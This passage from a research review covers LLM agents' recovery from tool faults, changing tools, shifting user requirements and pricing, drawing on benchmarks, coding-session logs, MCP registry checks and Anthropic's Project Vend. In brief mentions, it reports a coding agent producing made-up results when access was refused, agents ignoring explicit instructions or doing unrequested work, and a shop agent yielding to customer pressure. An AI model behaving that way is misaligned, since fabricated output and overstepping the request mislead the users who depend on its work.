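Explaining the fault to agents was nearly enough in Tian and colleagues' tasks, while giving them a list of constraints barely improved accuracy in AdaPlanBench. One possible reason is that a tool fault often needs only a local repair. The agent can call the tool again, use a substitute or convert a value to the right format, then continue with its plan. In AdaPlanBench, it may need a new plan that satisfies about 41 constraints.

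ToolMaze allows a partial test of this idea because the same warning applied to tasks with different structures. In some tasks the agent could use a substitute for the faulty tool, while in others it needed a different sequence of tools. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without and with the warning when a tool returned wrong data.

| Model | Substitute, temporary fault | Substitute, permanent fault | Other sequence, temporary fault | Other sequence, permanent fault |
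|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 → 51 | 7 → 48 | 7 → 27 | 6 → 16 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27 → 47 | 21 → 47 | 10 → 23 | 7 → 12 |
| GLM-5.1 | 17 → 37 | 19 → 38 | 6 → 7 | 3 → 6 |

With permanent faults, Sonnet gained 41 points from the warning when a substitute was available, but only 10 when it needed another sequence. This supports the idea that the warning helps most when the repair is simple.

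Difficulty with replanning can't be the only reason that gains were smaller on tasks with alternative sequences, because the gap also appears with temporary faults. A second call to the same tool fixes these faults, so the agent doesn't need a new plan in either kind of task. With temporary faults, Sonnet gained 42 points on tasks with a substitute but only 20 on those with alternative sequences. GLM-5.1's gains differed as much between the two kinds of task for temporary faults as for permanent ones. Wrong data may be harder to spot in the tasks with alternative sequences, which are also slightly longer.

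DeepSeek's results fit the explanation better. Its gains were 20 and 13 points for temporary faults, and 26 and 5 for permanent ones. The contrast is even clearer for GPT-5.5 on tasks with alternative sequences, where the warning raised its success rate on temporary wrong data from 7 to 59 per cent, but the model recovered from only 5 per cent of permanent errors. It could notice a bad result and call the tool again, but it rarely found an alternative sequence.

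The reminders also had less room to improve results. Perfect memory could have helped at most the 18 per cent of runs that ended early because agents kept breaking known constraints, whereas the faults in Tian and colleagues' tasks had lowered scores by 35 to 50 points.

Another difference is that the explanation often gave the agent information it had not worked out, while the reminder repeated what was already in its context. The results are therefore compatible. Many agents can make a simple repair once they know what is wrong, but remembering every requirement is not enough for them to make a good plan.

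### A memory of what worked before

An agent that has diagnosed a fault must still decide whether to retry, switch tools or stop. To help small models decide, Chen and colleagues gave them a memory that recorded which tools could replace one another and held rules for retrying, checking results and handing a task over to a human. It also contained estimates of how often earlier runs had recovered from each type of error with each tool.

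Each estimate comes from a count of runs that recovered and runs that did not. To keep a few early runs from having too much influence, the count can start with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. If six of the next eight runs recover, the estimate is

(6 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 70 per cent

This is only a rough substitute for q, the chance that a fault is temporary, which an agent using the earlier rule for retrying would otherwise have to guess. A run might recover because the agent switched tools or because the task was easy, so 70 per cent is not the chance that the next retry will work.

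Chen and colleagues also trained the models with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each attempt and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The practice tasks included impossible ones. A completed task earned

R = E × P

where E is an efficiency factor and P a penalty for repetition. E starts at 1 and falls by 0.02 for each step after the twelfth, but never below 0.3. P can be 1, 0.5 or 0, and becomes 0 if the agent makes the same call four or more times. An agent that finishes in 22 steps without repeating itself therefore earns 0.8. An unfinished task can earn up to 0.3 for the required actions that the agent did complete.

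The table shows the percentage of 402 retail tasks that each model completed. The researchers had not used these tasks for training or for the memory's initial estimates. The last column shows the results when they also added tools that offered other ways to get the same data.

| Model and help | No faults | Faults | Faults and extra tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no help | 64.3 | 20.1 | 31.9 |
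| Qwen3-4B, memory | 65.3 | 36.9 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, training | 64.5 | 26.4 | 38.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, both | 63.9 | 40.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, no help | 58.3 | 33.3 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, memory | 57.2 | 39.3 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, training | 56.8 | 37.4 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, both | 59.4 | 41.4 | 44.6 |

With both kinds of help, Qwen3-4B recovered almost half of the 44 points it had lost to the faults. Memory helped it more than training did. Qwen3-8B gained less from the memory. Stronger models might gain even less, but the researchers did not test any.

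After each run, the program updated the memory's estimates based on whether the test had scored the agent's work as a success. A working agent would often lack this feedback. An agent that books travel, for example, may never learn that a customer got the wrong hotel. Most of the gain didn't depend on these updates, though. On the full set of 1,339 tasks, which includes the training tasks, Qwen3-4B completed 23.2 per cent without memory, 37.8 per cent with fixed estimates and 41.6 per cent with updated ones.

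With no updates, the map and the rules together raised the score by 10.5 points, compared with 1.7 for the initial estimates alone. Chen and colleagues did not test the map and the rules separately, so we don't know whether the agent benefited more from information about other tools or from advice on when to use them.

The memory's effect also depended on the type of fault. It raised Qwen3-4B's score by about 25 points when tools returned server errors or garbled responses, but lowered it by 4.6 points when they returned false facts. Advice on how to recover helps little if the agent doesn't notice that anything is wrong. When the model also had the memory, training raised its score with false facts by 10.5 points, perhaps by making it more careful with tool results.

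The training transferred only weakly to other work. Without a memory for the new field, the retail-trained model gained 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 on a general test of tool use. It showed no clear gain on telecom tasks. Each trained model came from a single training run, so another run might produce a somewhat different result. Because the score didn't reward stopping correctly when a task was impossible, the experiment doesn't show that training can teach an agent when to stop.

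### The same error in a different place

An agent may also respond differently to the same error depending on where it appears in the conversation. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested this with 13 open-weight models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. The right response to each error was to repeat the call, correct an input, or stop and tell the user.

When a temporary error stayed in the tool's result, five of the first six models repeated the call in at most 37 per cent of cases. The researchers then removed the failed call from the conversation and described it in a note added to the user's message. After this change, the same five models almost always responded correctly to temporary errors and to errors they could fix by changing an input.

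Adding a sentence of advice, such as "a retry should succeed", also helped. Because the advice reveals the diagnosis, scores with it measure whether a model follows the advice. But even with identical advice, four of the six models did better when the error appeared in the note than in the tool's result.

Removing the failed call had a serious side effect in Llama models. When an error could not be fixed, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped in 95 per cent of cases if the conversation was left unchanged. It stopped in 2 per cent of cases when the researchers removed the failed call and put the note in the earlier message, and in 100 per cent when they kept the failed call and put the same note in a new user message after it.

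Stronger wording did not solve the problem. When the failed call was removed, Llama-3.1-8B never stopped in 60 attempts, even when the note ended with "Do not call any tool again." It stopped 59 times when the failed call was kept and followed by a new message. For the other models, keeping or removing the call made almost no difference on average, so the best format depends on the model.

Woo and colleagues then built a program that detects errors and adds the note automatically in a new message. On ToolMaze tasks with announced errors, it raised the success rate by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. Qwen3-8B's success rate with temporary errors rose from 3 to 43 per cent. To pass after a permanent error, the agent only had to stop, so these tasks don't test whether it could find another route.

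The program gave the right advice for only 30 per cent of the announced errors and no advice for most of the rest. A version that knew the exact type of every fault scored a further 17 to 19 points higher, even though it put its advice in the tool's result, which is usually the less effective place. Good information about a fault may therefore matter more than where the agent reads it.

On Kraishan's multi-step tasks, the automatic notes had no measurable effect. They appeared to help in a small test with a coding agent that had to fetch data from a service that refused access. The agent reported the problem in all 12 runs with the notes, but in only 7 of 12 without them. In the other 5, it produced a file of made-up results.

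Advice to retry can also cause harm. If a payment for a train ticket times out, it may still have gone through, and a second call could charge the traveller twice. Woo and colleagues recommend restricting automatic retry advice to calls that are safe to repeat. For other calls, the agent or the surrounding program should first check what happened.

These results also affect how we should read the other experiments. Tian and colleagues gave their explanation after a failed attempt, whereas Zhu and colleagues put a general warning in the instructions before the task. The explanation contained more information, but its timing may also have made it more effective. Researchers could test this by presenting the same text at both points.

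### Managing tools and procedures together

Qiao and colleagues built STEWARD to help agents that start with outdated procedures on Δτ-Bench, where tools change between tasks. In STEWARD, a language model manages both the agent's tools and its stored procedures.

STEWARD stores plans for whole tasks, instructions for individual operations and notes on how to call tools. It links them to show which procedures depend on which tools. When a tool disappears, STEWARD marks the procedures that need it as inactive but keeps them in case the tool returns. During a task, it selects suitable tools and procedures for the agent and looks for more if those are not enough.

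With DeepSeek-V3.2, STEWARD completed an average of 39.0 per cent of tasks across the six versions of the tools, compared with 36.4 per cent for SkillOpt, the best of the four existing methods. Its combined score for success and efficiency was on average 4.0 points higher than the best alternative's on tasks whose shortest path had become shorter, and 5.3 points higher on tasks whose shortest path had become longer. From the second version onward, the other methods used 1.2 to 5.5 times as many tokens as STEWARD to maintain their procedures.

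Updating procedures selectively worked slightly better than leaving them unchanged or rebuilding them for every version, the two strategies compared earlier. With GPT-5.5, selective updates raised the success rate to 40.8 per cent, 1.2 points above the unchanged library, and used 30 per cent fewer tokens than rebuilding.

Qiao and colleagues then tested the two kinds of search that STEWARD performs during a task. Searching only for more procedures made little difference. Searching only for more tools raised the success rate by 8.7 points, but it lowered the score by 2.8 points on tasks whose shortest path had become longer. When STEWARD searched for both, that score was 11.4 points higher than with the tool search alone. An agent can do little with a procedure if it lacks the required tools, and it may use a new tool inefficiently if it has no instructions.

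The underlying set of tools stays fixed during each task, so these results don't show whether STEWARD could complete a booking if a tool disappeared partway through.

### Would larger models solve the problem?

Zhu and colleagues estimate that fault tolerance improves 3.66 times more slowly with model size than the ability to complete ordinary tasks. They calculated this by fitting two straight lines to the results of the six open-weight models mentioned earlier:

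score = a + b × log₁₀(number of parameters)

The slope b, the expected gain from a tenfold increase in size, was 17.85 points for success without faults and 4.88 points for the recovery rate, a ratio of about 3.66.

This ratio is much less precise than it looks. The researchers give no margin of error for either slope, and dividing one uncertain number by another makes the result even more uncertain.

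The two Qwen3.5 models, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters, offer a rough check because they come from the same developer and generation. In the runs without a warning, the larger model's success rate without faults was 0.5 points higher, and its average recovery rate was almost the same. In the other set of runs, it led by 6.5 points in success and 3.2 in recovery, a ratio of about 2. Two models can't establish a general trend either, but they show how easily the ratio can change.

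The recovery rate also includes silent faults, which most of the models rarely recovered from. Better planning can't raise that part of the score much if a model almost never detects wrong data, so the average doesn't show how replanning alone improves with model size.

These six models differed more in how often they succeeded without faults than in how often they recovered from them. This doesn't show that agents must be vastly larger to cope with faults. The general warning raised Sonnet's average recovery rate by 22 points, more than four times the gain the fitted line predicts from a tenfold increase in size.

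### The abilities tested so far

The table lists the main interventions by the ability they were meant to supply. None of them involved telling the agent about a price change in the middle of a task, so they don't provide the comparison missing from CostBench.

| Ability | Help supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and diagnose a fault | An explanation of what was wrong | 25.5 to 35.5 points more tasks solved, compared with 3.5 to 11.5 from ten extra rounds |
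| Notice wrong data | A general warning to check results | Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from about 6 to between 25 and 28 per cent |
| Stop when nothing works | Permission to stop, as part of the same warning | On tasks with one path, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 9 to 60 per cent and Sonnet from 6 to 21 |
| Remember earlier requirements | A list of known constraints at every turn | Typically 5 to 15 points more valid plans, but under 3 points more accuracy for three of four models |
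| Improve a plan without breaking requirements | Feedback on the plan's quality | About 10 points more accuracy, but far fewer valid plans |
| Choose between retrying and switching | A memory of other tools, rules and past recoveries | Qwen3-4B rose from 20.1 to 36.9 per cent on unseen tasks |
| Learn how to recover | Reinforcement learning with faulty tools | Qwen3-4B rose from 20.1 to 26.4 per cent on unseen tasks, with little transfer to other fields |
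| Respond correctly to an error | A note in a new user message, with advice where possible | 10.5 to 14.2 points more success on ToolMaze, but no measurable effect on Kraishan's tasks |
| Replace outdated procedures | STEWARD's joint management of tools and procedures | 39.0 per cent of tasks completed, compared with 36.4 for the best existing method |

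## What records of real use show

Companies' usage statistics, logs of coding sessions, repeated checks of tool servers and reports on single deployments give some evidence of how often agents encounter changes in ordinary work. Experiments can't show this, because the researchers decide when something changes. None of the records isolates the tasks in which a tool, a price or the user's wishes changed midway, so they give only rough frequencies and partial evidence of how agents respond.

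### How often people change their minds

The most direct count comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers the company's coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. New users interrupted about 5 per cent of turns and experienced users about 9 per cent. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. The table shows the most common reasons.

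| Reason for interrupting | Share of interruptions, % |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32 |
| The agent was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17 |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7 |
| The user wanted to take the next step themselves | 7 |
| To change the requirements mid-task | 5 |

If the last figure is the same for new and experienced users, new users interrupt to change the requirements in roughly one turn in 400, and experienced users in one in 220. Users probably change what they want more often than this. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, so a user can easily wait for the agent to finish and then send a new request, which doesn't count as an interruption. The largest category looks more like users giving information late than changing their minds, although it also includes plain corrections.

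For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public software projects whose developers had chosen to log their work with coding agents. A language model labelled each session by how the user behaved. It classed the user as a "mind changer", someone who redirected the goal partway through, in 4.6 per cent of sessions in which the agent wrote practically all the code and 8.0 per cent of the others. One such user first asked the agent to hide a command and later to remove it.

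Each session has only one label, so a session in which the user mostly corrected details but changed the goal once may be counted in another category. Baumann and colleagues also warn against taking the labels at face value. Still, one session in 12 to 22 is far below the rate in InterruptBench, where every task includes a change.

Friction in general was much more common in the same dataset. Users interrupted 4.5 per cent of turns and objected to the agent's response in 45.7 per cent, but many of these users still wanted what they had first asked for. One user, for example, asked the agent to update a project's README file, and it began running installation commands instead. The user interrupted and repeated the original request word for word.

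Users seem especially likely to step in before the agent carries out a plan. In 14.7 per cent of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to finish planning, which makes up only 0.1 per cent of all tool calls. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans they are asked to approve, but only 3 per cent of requests for permission to take a single action. Some of the rejected plans were presumably bad. When a user changes direction at this point, the agent has little to undo. InterruptBench normally delivers its message later, after 60 per cent of the agent's actions.

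### What agents do when users object

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines these objections more closely, using 20,574 coding sessions from September 2024 to April 2026. Of these, 5,785 came from an earlier release of SWE-chat, so the two studies are not independent. GPT-5.4 identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or complained about its work. Two experts checked 200 of them and judged 93 per cent to be genuine.

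The agent broke an explicit instruction in 38 per cent of the episodes and misread what the developer wanted in 27 per cent. Tang and colleagues attribute 36 per cent to the agent failing to follow an instruction it had clearly received, and only 4.3 per cent to lost context, such as deleting something the developer had asked to keep.

This suggests that forgetting is a minor problem, as in AdaPlanBench, where reminders barely improved accuracy. But it is hard to tell from a log whether an agent forgot an instruction or ignored it. GPT-5.4's labels for causes matched the experts' in 72 per cent of cases, and the model could not determine the cause in more than a quarter of episodes.

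Only 9 per cent of episodes in the logs show how the problem was resolved. In 91 per cent of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 3 per cent it corrected itself. These figures make agents look worse at self-correction than they are, because Tang and colleagues included only problems that a developer had mentioned, which leaves out mistakes an agent fixed before anyone complained.

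The differences between types of error are more informative. Agents corrected themselves in about 20 per cent of resolved episodes involving malformed commands or tool calls. Tang and colleagues point out that such mistakes often produce an immediate error message. This fits the fault-injection results, in which agents recovered from announced faults much more often than from silent ones. The evidence is thin, however, because agents corrected themselves in only about 45 resolved episodes across all types of error.

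Agents in real use also sometimes stop when they lack something they need. In Anthropic's sample, when Claude Code stopped by itself, it did so to request missing credentials or access 12 per cent of the time, and to clarify a vague or incomplete request 13 per cent of the time. We don't know whether the agent had lost its access during the task or never had it, or how often it carried on when it should have stopped.

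SWE-chat may be missing the worst failures, because a session's log never reaches the public project if the developer abandons everything the agent produced. The captured sessions have an average success rating of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average would fall to 58.6 if 20 per cent of all sessions were missing for this reason and deserved a rating of zero. Developers might plausibly give up on a session when the agent responds badly to a change in what they want, so such cases could be especially underrepresented.

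Even complete logs wouldn't show how well the agent would have done if the user had not changed their mind. Sessions with a change may involve harder or less clearly defined tasks, so comparing their success rate with that of other sessions would not measure how much the change itself hurt the agent's performance.

*AgentLogs* (2026), a larger dataset, could at least provide better counts. It contains 635,886 sessions from GitHub, nearly all of them with GitHub's own Copilot agent. It records the developer's request, the agent's actions and the outcome, so researchers could look for tools that worked early in a session and failed later.

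### How often tools disappear

*Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) checked 1,000 randomly chosen servers from the official Model Context Protocol registry on 24 October and 24 November 2026. Forty servers were unreachable on the first date and 119 on the second. One host accounted for 47 of the November failures.

Of the 960 servers that were reachable in October, 85 were unreachable a month later. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found that servers open to the internet disappeared much faster. In July 2026, 193 of 464 were missing after about three days. Many of these were probably temporary deployments.

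The table converts these figures into a rough hourly chance that a working server disappears, assuming losses are spread evenly over time. It also includes the MCPEvol-Bench figure given earlier.

| Record | Loss | Chance per server per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 8.9 per cent in a month | 1 in 8,000 |
| Wang and colleagues, without the failed host | 4.2 per cent in a month | 1 in 17,500 |
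| Liu and colleagues | Working share fell from 72.7 to 52.0 per cent between weeks 1 and 12 | 1 in 5,500 |
| *Exposed by Design* | 41.6 per cent in three days | 1 in 130 |

At the first of these rates, an agent that relies on four servers for an hour has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing one, far lower than in the fault-injection experiments.

An agent is much more likely to find a server already down when it starts than to lose it midway through a task. Wang and colleagues could not reach 4 per cent of the servers in October and 12 per cent in November. Experiments that break a tool on its first call may therefore be closer to ordinary use than those that break it midway. Failures on the first call would be rarer with tools that a user has recently installed and tested.

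Two checks a month apart can't distinguish a short outage from a permanent withdrawal. Six of the 40 servers that were unreachable in October were reachable again in November. The checks also don't measure how often individual calls fail because of timeouts or usage limits, which may affect agents more often than the loss of a whole server.

The registry gave little warning of these losses. By November, 86 servers that had previously revealed their protocol version no longer did, mostly because they were unreachable. The registry still listed the same address for 78 of them, so an agent or developer relying on the listing would have discovered the problem only by trying to connect.

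### How often tools change while still working

A server can also stay online and change what it offers. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the registry entries of 19,099 servers for 89 days. On a typical day, 1.47 per cent of the entries changed. If each day's changes affected a random set of servers, about 36 per cent would have changed at least once within 30 days:

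1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 36 per cent

The measured share was only 11.9 per cent, because the same servers changed repeatedly. Among servers with enough observations, the most active 5 per cent produced 61 per cent of the changes, and about three quarters never changed.

The daily rate is the better guide to changes during a task. It implies an average chance of about 1 in 1,600 that a given server will change in a given hour. For an agent with stored procedures, the 30-day share matters more, because a procedure is out of date whether its server has changed once or ten times. The agent would benefit from checking the most active servers often and the others only occasionally.

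These figures are only a rough guide to changes in the tools themselves, because a registry entry can change even if only its version number does, and a server's tools can change while its entry stays the same. In the version histories that Liu and colleagues studied for MCPEvol-Bench, the most common changes were rewritten tool descriptions and new tools, which often cause no error to alert an agent.

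Sometimes the way programs connect to tools changes. On 28 July 2026, a new version of the Model Context Protocol removed the opening exchange that programs had used to connect to servers. Four months later, Wang and colleagues found that 400 of the 549 servers whose version they could identify still responded only to the old method. A program that supports only the new method can't connect to those servers, however well its model replans. They therefore recommend that programs keep the old method as a fallback.

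### Prices in a shop run by an agent

There seems to be no comparable count of how often prices change during agents' tasks. Anthropic's *Project Vend* is a well-documented case involving costs. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. It could search the web, email suppliers, keep notes, talk to customers and set prices. Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, acted as the wholesaler and stocked the shelves.

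The agent responded to changes in what customers wanted. When an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others followed, and the agent began offering "specialty metal items". After another employee suggested taking pre-orders, it announced a pre-order service.

It handled prices much worse. It quoted prices for metal items without researching their cost, and then bought many cubes to sell for less than it had paid, which caused the steepest drop in the shop's value. It raised a price in response to high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. It also kept selling Coke Zero for $3 after a customer pointed out that employees could get it free from the fridge next to the shop.

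The agent also failed to stick to a new plan. An employee questioned its 25 per cent discount for Anthropic staff, since they made up almost all its customers. The agent agreed and, after further discussion, announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It had evidently understood the problem. It may have lost track of the decision, because its full history didn't fit in its context and it had to rely on notes, or it may have given in to customers who kept asking. Anthropic mentions both poor memory and excessive willingness to please as general weaknesses of the agent.

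The shop is weak evidence about mid-task price changes, because Anthropic doesn't describe a supplier raising a price after the agent had made a plan. The agent lost money on the cubes because it hadn't checked what they cost. Under the earlier rule for checking, it should have searched before every quote for an expensive item, since a search costs far less than selling a cube at a loss.

Anthropic's report on the second phase of *Project Vend* (2025) describes a clearer case of adaptation. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The shop's agent and a second agent acting as its chief executive both supported the idea, and the second agent drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. Another employee then told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, and the second agent cancelled the plan. The law already existed when the plan was proposed,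 so the agents learned of an existing constraint late. They failed to look for it but dropped the plan once told, much as agents in the experiments often recovered after an explanation.

Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared in the shop's second phase. Anthropic used newer models, showed the agent what it had paid for each item, and instructed it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. The company considers these required checks one of the most effective changes, but we can't tell how much they contributed, because Anthropic also improved the agent's other tools and instructions, and employees had grown tired of pressing for discounts.

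A single measure can also give a misleading picture of the second agent's effect. After Anthropic introduced it, the number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A refund cost the shop all the revenue from a sale, while a discount usually cost it only part.

Anthropic, which makes the model, published both reports, and they concentrate on memorable failures, many of which employees provoked on purpose. The cases show what can go wrong, but we can't estimate how often it does because Anthropic doesn't say how many prices the agent set correctly.
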